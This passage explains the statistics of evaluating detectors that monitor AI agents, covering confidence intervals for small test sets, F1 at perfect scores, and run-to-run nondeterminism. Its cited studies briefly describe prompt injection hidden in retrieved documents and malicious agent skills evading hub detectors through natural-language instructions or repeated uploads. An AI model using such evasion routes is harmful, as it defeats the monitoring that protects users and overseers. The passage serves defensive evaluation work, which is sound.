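The figure of 0.744 comes from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, in which Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variance directly. They gave 16 language models the 100 most recent public problems on LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and dropped one problem after some requests for it failed. Each model attempted each of the other 99 problems five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. LeetCode's software judged all 15,840 attempts. The summary figures below cover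 only the detailed prompt and the 14 models that ran under consistent settings.

On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models.

Zhou and colleagues then compared three 95% intervals for each model's score: a pooled interval that treats its 495 runs (99 problems, five runs each) as independent, the correct interval for new problems, and the correct interval for those 99 problems. For GPT-4.1, these were 8.6, 18.2 and 4.1 percentage points wide, respectively. Across the models, the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. It is too wide for the fixed set because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation between runs.

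They also simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models, with known true averages. The pooled intervals, which were meant to contain the average for new problems 95% of the time, did so only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals built by resampling whole problems contained it about 95% of the time. With suitable intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

Unlimited repetition can reduce the variance of a single run by a factor of at most 1 + W/B, which equals 1/ρ. Across models, this factor had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. For the median model, repeated runs could therefore narrow a confidence interval by at most 14%. Switching to the minimal prompt changed the factor by a median of only 0.05.

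Repeats can still be worth buying if new problems are expensive. Let c_p be the cost of adding a problem and c_g the cost of one run. A budget then pays for N(c_p + R × c_g), and the variance is smallest at

R* = √[(W × c_p) / (B × c_g)]

With the measured variances, repeating a problem becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Five runs per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run, and the same formula gives 50 runs at about 8,900 times. A scenario could cost that much if a specialist took a day to write it and a run cost a few cents. Even then, repeated runs could reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1/ρ.

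Zhou and colleagues' main concern about generalizing these numbers is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They used 0.3, while studies that sample many attempts at a programming problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. A higher temperature would probably increase the variation between runs and make repeats more useful, as would a test with more problems of middling difficulty. The problems were the newest available, not a random sample, so "new problems" has no precise definition here. The results cover programs that a model writes in one go, and a detector reading long transcripts could behave quite differently.

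### When runs vary more than scenarios

In Wang's analysis of CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the uncertainty came from variation between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total uncertainty was about the same at both temperatures.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature to get steadier answers can be a mistake. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes zero. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A detector run at temperature zero may therefore show no disagreement between runs and still have an error rate that is just as hard to estimate.

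Wang reaches a more favourable view of repeats than Zhou and colleagues, mostly because the paper studies comparisons between models. The same questions tend to be hard for two similar models. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of that shared difficulty, so more of the remaining variation comes from randomness between runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs. Averaging several runs therefore helps a team tell which of two similar detectors does better on the same scenarios, but it doesn't make eight scenarios a good sample of live use.

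Answers to creative tasks can also vary more between runs than between prompts. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, collecting 100 answers from each model to each of ten versions of the prompt. Variation between runs accounted for 33.7% of the total variance in the number of ideas per answer, and the choice of prompt for only 4.2%. For the originality of the ideas, runs accounted for 10.6% and prompts for 36.4%. Most of the remaining variance came from differences between models.

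For a single model, these figures imply an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.3 for the number of ideas and 0.8 for originality, if differences in how well each prompt suits a particular model count as differences between prompts. With eight prompts run 50 times each, the 400 runs would then be worth only about 25 independent observations for the number of ideas and 10 for originality. The ten prompts were also versions of a single task, so they probably differ less than eight separate scenarios would.

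An average score doesn't show which case applies. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models scored about 83% on each set, but results on the table questions were more consistent from run to run and varied more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty less for the table questions.

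NIST's comparison comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 22 models on three benchmarks. The report uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and treat those difficulties as draws from a wider distribution. This can give narrower intervals for new questions than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of similar questions. However, the method needs some variation in the results, and there is none when all 400 verdicts are correct.

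### The same mistake in psychology and ecology

Psychologists encountered this problem in experiments on language. A researcher might show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to a large group of people and find that they read the nouns faster. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those 40 words, but the nouns may have been easier than most nouns. Coleman raised the issue in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973 with a paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The fallacy is to analyse test items as if they were the only ones of interest, then draw conclusions about items in general.

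Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* used simulations to measure how often treating items as fixed leads to false positives. In extreme cases, standard tests produced them at least ten times as often as they should have. But R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out that treating items as fixed is fine when the conclusions concern only those items. The 0.75% is likewise fine as a figure for the eight scenarios.

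Ecologists call a closely related error pseudoreplication. Suppose a researcher warms one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each. The samples can show that the ponds differ, but not that warming caused the difference, because only one pond was warmed. In the detector example, each scenario corresponds to a pond and each run to a water sample. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, checked 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

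### What repeated runs are good for

Repeated runs measure how much the detector's verdicts vary on the same scenario, which a single run can't do. If a detector misjudges one of the scenarios in 5% of runs, a single run of that scenario has a 5% chance of showing the error, and 50 runs have a 92% chance of showing it at least once.

A rough estimate of the intraclass correlation takes far fewer than 50 runs. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from two runs on half of their problems and checked it against the other half. The estimates were off by about 0.1 on average, and much of that error came from how the problems were split. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem to decide whether more would be worthwhile.

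Knowing whether errors are intermittent or persistent also helps the team decide how to fix them. If a detector errs at random in 10% of runs on a scenario, taking the majority verdict of three runs lowers the error rate on that scenario to 2.8%. If it gets the scenario wrong on every run, the majority verdict will be wrong too, and the team has to change the detector.

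## How wide are the error bars on precision, recall and F1?

The 31% bound is for the overall error rate across all eight scenarios, but recall depends only on the four positive ones. For four correct answers out of four, the exact 95% interval is 40% to 100%, with the lower limit given by 0.025^(1/4). For eight out of eight, the interval starts at 63%. Both intervals are two-sided, as in most papers, so they are a little wider than the one-sided bounds given earlier. A detector that catches only 45% of violations in new situations would catch all four test violations about once in 24 tries.

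Precision is calculated only on the scenarios the detector flags, so the number of flags is the sample size. In the running example the detector flagged four, which gives the same interval of 40% to 100%. A detector that flagged only one scenario, correctly, would also have a precision of 1.00, but its exact interval would run from 2.5% to 100%.

### One wrong scenario costs more than a tenth of F1

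If each scenario counts once, F1 can take only a few values near the top of its range:

| Errors on the eight scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| One false alarm | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| One miss | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| Two false alarms | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| One miss and one false alarm | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| Two misses | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 |

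If each of the eight scenarios is counted once, no detector can have an F1 between 0.889 and 1 on this test. Counting all 400 verdicts allows scores in that gap, such as 0.997 for a single miss. This makes F1 look more finely measured than it is, because the 400 verdicts come from repeats of the same eight scenarios.

The open-source tool garak scans language models for security weaknesses and ranks its own detectors by F1. Its *Detector Quality Metrics* places scores above 0.8 in the top tier, "excellent", and scores above 0.6 and up to 0.8 in the next tier, "good". On the eight scenarios, a detector with one error is still rated "excellent", and one with any two errors is rated "good". A detector that flags every scenario scores 0.667, so it would also be rated "good".

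### Five intervals for the same four answers

Statisticians have several ways to compute an interval for a proportion, and the results differ most when the sample is small and the score is perfect. Below, n is the number of scenarios and p̂ is the share the detector got right.

The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With a perfect score, 1 − p̂ is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With three correct out of four, it runs from 33% to 117%, though a proportion can't exceed 100%.

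The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. A program draws n results at random from the n actual results, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. If all four answers are correct, every simulated score is 100%, so the interval again has no width.

The Wilson interval also uses the bell curve, but it takes the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed score. It keeps a candidate θ if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. For a perfect score, the steps are:

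- keep θ if 1 − θ ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)
- square both sides and divide by 1 − θ, which gives 1 − θ ≤ 3.84 × θ/n
- rearrange to get θ ≥ n/(n + 3.84)

For four scenarios, the lower end is 4/7.84, or 51%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact method used above, includes every value of θ except those that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one a probability below 2.5%. For a perfect score, the lower end is the value of θ for which θ^n = 0.025.

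In a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior, four successes in four trials give a Beta(5, 1) posterior. Cutting 2.5% off each end gives a 95% interval of 48% to 99.5%, which excludes 100%, the rate that fits the data best. Taking the most probable 95% of the posterior instead gives 55% to 100%.

| Method | 4 of 4 correct | 3 of 4 correct | 8 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% to 100% | 33% to 117% | 100% to 100% |
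| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 25% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 51% to 100% | 30% to 95% | 68% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 40% to 100% | 19% to 99% | 63% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 48% to 99.5% | 28% to 95% | 66% to 99.7% |

A zero-width interval is worse than no interval because it looks like proof of certainty. garak uses a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and prints an interval only when a detector has at least 50 labelled samples. Eight scenarios would fall short. But if the team entered its 400 verdicts as 400 samples, garak would print an F1 of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

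### How often each interval contains the truth

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated data, where the true answer is known, in their position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They argue that normal intervals suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but fail on the small, specialised ones that are becoming common. On real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem maths competition, they found that some normal intervals had zero width and others went past 100%.

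For the simulations, they drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each value, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. They then built each kind of interval at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy.

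Normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated confidence in small samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For smaller samples in the same set-up, an exact calculation gives coverage of 73% with eight questions and 50% with three. With three questions, a model gets all of them right or all of them wrong half the time, and either result gives a zero-width interval that misses the true value.

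Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as their confidence level states, at every test-set size. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained it more often than that, which makes them wider than necessary on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

That ranking calls for some care because the first simulations drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed. This match gives Bayesian intervals the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew accuracies from other distributions and tried fixing accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide in small samples when the true accuracies clustered together, but their coverage generally didn't drop below that of the normal intervals.

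Average coverage can also hide low coverage at particular true rates. Suppose a detector's true recall is 50%. It catches all four positive scenarios 6.25% of the time, and the Wilson interval then starts at 51%, which excludes the true value. It catches none of them equally often, and the interval again excludes 50%, so coverage is 87.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, but its coverage never drops below 95%, whatever the true rate. A team comparing prototypes can reasonably prefer Wilson, but Clopper–Pearson is better for a claim that other people will rely on, because its coverage is guaranteed.

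### Intervals for repeated runs

The second set of simulations grouped the questions, as in a reading test with several questions per passage. Miller's clustered standard error allows for such groups but relies on the central limit theorem. In small samples, its intervals missed their stated coverage, as did those from every method that ignored the groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

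That model is hierarchical, which means that it describes the individual groups and the population they come from. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) have also proposed hierarchical Bayesian models for AI evaluations. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues used:

- the overall accuracy θ has a uniform prior
- each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution centred on θ
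- d controls how much groups differ, and has a Gamma(1, 1) prior with a mean of 1

When d is small, most groups are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), which has a median of 0.59 under the prior.

The running example fits this model if each scenario is a group of 50 runs. The chance that one scenario produces 50 correct verdicts is the product of (dθ + j)/(d + j) for j from 0 to 49. Raising that to the eighth power, weighting by the priors and integrating numerically gives a 95% probability that the detector's error rate on new scenarios is below about 18%. The limit is 28% if we fix the intraclass correlation at 1, so that repeats add no information, and 8% if we fix it at 0.5. The model handles repeated runs properly, but we can't learn how errors cluster from a record with no errors, so the answer depends heavily on the prior for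 d.

### Does the choice of method matter in practice?

Bowyer and colleagues respond to the objection that normal intervals work well enough when their assumptions hold. They agree, but argue that nobody can say in advance how large a sample has to be, since it depends on the case, so they deliberately don't name a cut-off. The alternatives take a few lines of code and do no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to risk using normal intervals.

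Another objection is that Bayesian results depend on the prior. They accept this and use uniform priors so that the benchmark results, not earlier opinions, determine the error bars. A more informative prior could narrow the interval, but it would be justified only by reliable prior information. However, a uniform prior is also an opinion, as Winkler and colleagues argued, and with eight clean scenarios it affects the result a good deal.

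The extra computation is a weaker objection. The slowest Bayesian calculation in their tests took 200 milliseconds, which is trivial compared with running a language model.

### An interval for a perfect F1

F1 is a ratio of counts, not an average, so the formulas for a proportion don't apply to it directly. The delta method extends the normal interval to F1 by approximating the ratio as linear near the estimate. The resulting standard error is √[F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)/(2TP + FP + FN)], which is zero when F1 is 1. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals also contained the true F1 too rarely, while the coverage of a Bayesian interval stayed close to its stated confidence level.

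The Bayesian method gives each of the four outcomes (true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative) an unknown probability. The uniform prior over these probabilities is a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Counting each scenario once, the interval for the running example follows in five steps:

1. Add the counts 4, 0, 0 and 4 to the prior. The posterior is Dirichlet(5, 1, 1, 5).
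2. Let J = TP/(TP + FP + FN), using the unknown probabilities instead of the counts. J is the share of true positives once we set true negatives aside.
3. In a Dirichlet distribution, such a share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are sums of the original ones. J therefore follows Beta(5, 1 + 1), or Beta(5, 2).
4. The chance that J is below x is 6x⁵ − 5x⁶. This equals 2.5% at x = 0.359 and 97.5% at x = 0.957.
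5. F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), which rises steadily with J, so we can convert the two ends directly. They become 0.528 and 0.978.

The 95% interval for F1 is therefore 0.53 to 0.98, with a median of 0.85. The same posterior gives a 65% chance that the true F1 is above garak's threshold of 0.8 and a 30% chance that it is above 0.9.

These error bars depend heavily on the prior. The optimist and sceptic below are the same as in the earlier discussion of priors. Their 20 imaginary earlier scenarios are split evenly between positives and negatives, and the errors in those scenarios are split evenly between misses and false alarms.

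| Prior | Posterior for J | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) | Beta(5, 2) | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Jeffreys, Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Beta(4.5, 1) | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Optimist, one error in 20 | Beta(13.5, 1) | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Sceptic, four errors in 20 | Beta(12, 4) | 0.68 to 0.96 |

The optimist's interval was already 0.81 to 1.00 before the test, so it looks impressive largely because of the prior. The uniform prior is too pessimistic because its median F1 is 0.45, and few teams would expect a detector they had chosen to test to score that low.

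The Dirichlet model also treats the number of positive scenarios as random, although the team fixed it by writing four of each kind. If we instead assume an even split and give recall and the false-positive rate separate uniform priors, the interval becomes 0.57 to 0.98. Whether the split is fixed or random therefore matters less than the choice of prior.

Readers who want no prior can apply the other methods to J. All four scenarios that count towards J are true positives, so its exact interval starts at 40% and its Wilson interval at 51%. The same formula converts these to F1 intervals of 0.57 to 1.00 and 0.68 to 1.00. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) compares four non-Bayesian methods and recommends two based on Wilson's approach for test sets of up to 100 cases, because they had better coverage and length than the normal and Clopper–Pearson versions.

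The normal and bootstrap intervals have zero width here, so they are no help. The other methods put the lower end of the F1 interval between 0.53 and 0.68, unless the team uses strong prior beliefs.

### Averaging F1 and pooling the counts

A team with repeated runs also has to decide how to combine them. It can add up the counts from all runs and compute F1 once, compute F1 for each run and take the average, or average precision and recall separately and compute F1 from the two averages. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) warned that papers and software packages use incompatible methods to compute F1 in cross-validation, where researchers split their data into parts and test on each part in turn. This makes published results inconsistent, and repeated runs raise the same problem.

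In the earlier example, a detector misses one positive scenario in 10 of its 50 runs and raises a false alarm on one negative scenario in every run. If each round of eight verdicts, one per scenario, is treated as a separate test and the 10 misses fall in different rounds, F1 is 0.75 in those rounds and 0.889 in the other 40. The average is 0.861. Pooling the counts gives 0.864, and computing F1 from mean precision (0.79) and mean recall (0.95) gives 0.863. The choice of method makes little difference here because every round contains the same mix of positives and negatives.

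It matters far more if the team computes F1 for each scenario and then averages the eight scores. Three positive scenarios score 1, and the one with misses scores 80/90, or 0.889. The negative scenario with false alarms scores 0. The other three negative scenarios have no positives and no alarms, so their F1 is 0/0. The average is 0.49 if the software enters 0 for these three, 0.78 if it leaves them out, and 0.86 if it enters 1.

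Averaging F1 across scenarios can give even the perfect detector a low score. F1 is 0/0 in each of its four negative scenarios, so software that enters 0 for them would report an average F1 of 0.50 for 400 correct verdicts. Forman and Scholz also point out that researchers miss oddities in single parts of a test once the results are averaged. Pooling the counts avoids the undefined cases, but the pooled counts still include repeats of the same scenarios, so the interval has to be based on the number of scenarios.

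### Precision when the behaviour is rare

The precision interval of 40% to 100% holds only for situations with the same half-and-half mix as the test. In live use most agents may be following their instructions. If a share π of situations involve a violation, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

When π is small, precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate f, and the team has only four negative scenarios to estimate it from. The table assumes perfect recall and shows the precision at several false-positive rates.

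| True false-positive rate | Chance of no false alarm on four negatives | Precision if half are violations | Precision if 1% are | Precision if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 81% | 95% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 41% | 83% | 5% | 0.5% |

The test barely distinguishes these rows, but they would mean very different work for a person checking alarms. If violations occur in 1% of situations and the false-positive rate is 5%, about five out of six alarms would be false.

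*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through a similar case for systems that protect people from faked video and voice calls. A hypothetical system stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of genuine calls through. If 1% of calls are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3% when 0.1% of calls are attacks, or about 11 false alarms for every attack stopped, and to 0.9% when 0.01% are attacks. If the system let 99.9% of genuine calls through, its precision at the 0.1% attack rate would rise to 47.4%.

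Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a range of plausible attack rates, since nobody knows the real rate exactly. They also note that deliberately difficult harmless cases may make a system look worse in testing than it would on ordinary traffic. If the team wrote the four negative scenarios as near-misses, the false-positive rate in live use could be lower than the test suggests. But four scenarios without a false positive are too few to establish a low rate in either setting.

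A detector with low precision can still be worth using. Ho and colleagues point out that many more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a phone call to confirm a large payment than when it blocks routine calls. Checking only the riskiest decisions also raises precision, because attacks make up a larger share of them.

### Small groups inside a larger test

A detector can have narrow error bars overall and still be almost untested on one kind of case. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a small model that checks retrieved documents for hidden instructions aimed at an AI assistant. It classifies each document, together with the user's question, as safe, suspicious or malicious. The main test had 659 records.

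| Class | Records | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 311 | 0.994 | 0.977 to 0.998 |
| Safe | 342 | 0.974 | 0.951 to 0.986 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 0.167 | 0.030 to 0.564 |

The model labelled only one of the six suspicious records correctly. Overall accuracy was still 97.4%, because getting all six right instead of all six wrong would raise it by only 0.9 percentage points. Rai says the result for suspicious records is too noisy to trust. The exact 95% confidence interval for recall on this class runs from 0.4% to 64%.

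Four of the five errors in that class were cautious, with the model calling a suspicious record malicious, so the score of 0.167 makes the model look more dangerous than it was on these records. But the interval runs from 3% to 56%, which is too wide to show whether the model can recognise borderline cases at all. The running example has even fewer positive scenarios, only four, and the perfect score on them makes the small sample easier to overlook.

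### A perfect score with exact intervals

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) report a result much like the running example, but with far more detail about how they got it. Their program looks for AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. They tested it on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, ran the test five times, and took the majority verdict for each case. The program detected all 12 agents and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

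They reported precision and recall as 1.00, with exact 95% intervals of 0.74 to 1.00 that count each of the 12 agents once rather than all 60 runs. They reported F1 as 1.00 without an interval; a uniform Dirichlet prior would give one of 0.80 to 0.99. The exact interval for the false-positive rate, based on nine clean workloads, is 0 to 34%, so the test doesn't establish how many false alarms the program would raise across a company.

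The majority vote also hid four misses, because it counted two agents as detected when the program had found each of them in only three of the five runs. Pooling the runs gives 56 detections out of 60, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.97. One of the two agents connected to its language model only intermittently. When Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals, the program reported it 15 times, or 38%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 54%.

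They also ran the whole test five times with administrator rights. The program missed the intermittent agent in all five runs, and recall was 0.92, with an interval of 0.62 to 1.00. The misses were due to timing, not the extra rights. The agent closed its connection at about the time of the last scan, so a difference of up to a second determined whether the program detected it.

Precision in this test depended on which harmless workloads the researchers chose. Three of the nine were "behavioural twins", which act exactly like an agent but connect to an ordinary service instead of a language model. A simpler rule used for comparison flagged all three twins and one other harmless workload, which gave it a precision of 0.69. Without the twins, its precision would have been 0.90. The exact interval around 0.69, from 0.39 to 0.91, accounts for chance but not for the choice of workloads.

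Canale and Soulis write that the perfect figures "flatter Agent Detector more than any other in this paper". They had changed Agent Detector after seeing it fail on one of the harmless workloads and four of the agents, so those cases were no longer a fair test. They also scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when its traces were easiest to find. They conclude that the test shows where each kind of detector fails but is too small to rank them. The exact intervals support that caution, but they account only for the number of cases, not for the changes made to the program between tests.

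## What does zero disagreement between runs or between judges show?

A team can measure run-to-run disagreement without labelling anything, because the measure compares a detector's verdicts only with one another. A rate of zero therefore doesn't mean the verdicts are right, as Detector X showed.

Suppose a detector flags a scenario with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent. Two runs differ if the first raises an alarm and the second doesn't, which has probability q(1 − q), or the other way round, which is equally likely. The chance that two runs differ is therefore

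2q(1 − q)

If the agent really does break its instructions in the scenario, q is also the detector's recall on it:

| Recall on a positive scenario (q) | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

A detector that catches the violation in 5% of runs has the same disagreement rate between runs as one that catches it in 95%. A detector that always misses the violation (q = 0) has zero disagreement. If the team improves it until it catches the violation half the time, disagreement rises to 50%, the highest value possible.

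ClawHub-Mod uses fixed rules to screen "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people share for AI agents to load. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested it on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. It blocked none of the harmless skills and only 66 of the malicious ones, a recall of 7.4%. Because the rules are fixed, every run would miss the same 820, and agreement between runs would not reveal the misses. In 628 of those cases the rules did not cover the malicious behaviour, and in another 174 the attack was an instruction in ordinary language instead of code.

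### What 50 identical verdicts show

After fifty identical verdicts on one scenario, q could still be between 0 and 1. If m is the probability of the less common verdict, solving (1 − m)^50 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on m of 5.8%. At that bound, two further runs would differ 11% of the time (2 × 0.058 × 0.942 = 0.11). The upper bound on the average m across all eight scenarios is lower, at the 0.75% given earlier.

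Counting pairs of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fifty runs form 1,225 pairs, so eight scenarios give 9,800 pairs with no disagreements. Applying the rule of three to the pairs would put the disagreement rate below 0.03%. But each run appears in 49 pairs, and the team has only 400 verdicts. The correct upper bound on average disagreement across the eight scenarios is 2 × 0.0075 × 0.9925, where 0.0075 is 3/400. That is 1.5%, about 50 times higher.

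### Why runs can match whether or not they are right

Several ordinary features of a test produce identical verdicts regardless of their quality:

- Fixed rules in code give the same output whenever the input is the same.
- At temperature zero, a language model always picks its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), at least in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes.
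- A fixed random seed makes a model repeat its random choices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request, so runs can match even above temperature zero.
- A cache returns a stored reply when the same prompt arrives again.
- A majority vote, if the team takes it before comparing runs, hides changes in the individual verdicts.

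A model gives each possible token a score y and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(y/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose a detector replies with a single token and "yes" scores 0.4 higher than "no". At T = 1, the detector answers "yes" 60% of the time and two runs disagree 48% of the time. At T = 0.1, it answers "yes" 98% of the time and two runs disagree 3.5% of the time. As T approaches zero, the disagreement disappears, even though the scores have not changed and "yes" may be wrong.

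Majority voting also reduces disagreement between runs. If a detector flags a scenario in 90% of runs, two single runs differ 18% of the time, but two majority votes, each over five runs, differ only 1.7% of the time. A detector that flags the scenario in 10% of runs has the same disagreement rates, but if the scenario contains a violation, the majority vote misses it 99% of the time.

### How much models vary at temperature zero

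Hosted language models' outputs often vary between runs, even at temperature zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, but on only 50% of college maths questions.

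GPT-3.5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o on the same 100 maths questions, giving the same answer all ten times on 89 of them. But it was right on only 34 of those and repeated the same wrong answer ten times on the other 55. Its median accuracy was 38%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o, so a team that chose the more consistent model for this task would have chosen the less accurate one.

Atil and colleagues found that, across all the models and tasks, agreement and accuracy tended to rise together when the prompt included examples. This is partly because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. Agreement can therefore be a useful hint when comparing many models, but it is unreliable evidence about any one of them.

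Those models are old now, but later work explains why the variation occurs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, msuiche shows that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

When repeated runs of a hosted model differ, the usual cause is that the server handles several customers' requests together in a batch whose size changes with demand. A change in batch size can change the order of the calculations. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that this is the main reason hosted models vary. Rounding alone doesn't make runs differ. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a graphics chip repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same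 result each time. The lab's conclusion is also consistent with a check by Atil and colleagues, who got identical results from a small Llama model on their own machines with the usual speed optimisations turned off.

According to msuiche, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and got 80 different replies. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also traces differences to the number and version of the chips. These differences are strongest in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can change the chain of thought.

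Different replies can still contain the same verdict. On a task about joke versions of film and band names, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 95.2% of questions, but the full text of its replies was never identical across all ten. For a detector, the share of verdicts that change is more useful than the share of replies whose wording changes. Yang and colleagues cite documentation for skill-scanner, Cisco's detector of malicious skills, which reports that the verdict changed on 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero. A detector could show no disagreement when tested on a quiet server, then start to vary under heavier traffic.

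### F1 can be stable while verdicts change

Yang and colleagues also ran four detectors three times on each of seven datasets. All four used the language model Qwen3.6 at their default temperatures. F1 was mostly stable, and its standard deviation across runs exceeded 0.02 in only five of the 28 detector-dataset combinations.

Individual verdicts were much less stable. On one set of skills from public sites, Tencent's detector AI-Infra-Guard had a mean F1 of 0.891 with a standard deviation of 0.011, but its verdicts on 31.9% of the skills differed across the three runs.

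F1 can be identical across runs even when the verdicts differ, because it depends only on the total numbers of true positives, false positives and misses. Suppose a test contains ten malicious skills and the detector raises no false alarms. It misses skills 1 and 2 in the first run, 3 and 4 in the second, and 5 and 6 in the third. Every run has eight true positives and two misses, so F1 is 16/18, or 0.889, each time, even though the verdict changed on six of the ten skills.

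F1 can look steady even when errors don't cancel exactly. Suppose a detector has an independent 85% chance of catching each of 150 malicious skills in every run, again with no false alarms. The number it catches has a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 4.4, which gives F1 a standard deviation of about 0.017. Yet each skill has a 1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³, or 38%, chance of getting different verdicts across three runs. Adding more skills would make F1 steadier without changing the 38% expected to get different verdicts.

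These changes matter to anyone relying on the verdict for a particular skill. If each scan has an 85% chance of catching a malicious skill, and its author uploads it three times, there is a 39% chance that at least one copy gets through.

F1 isn't always steady, either. On the dataset where AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict most often, for 64.3% of skills, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.061. The verdicts may have changed so often because one high-severity finding is enough to block a skill but one medium-severity finding isn't, so a small change in the model's rating can reverse the verdict.

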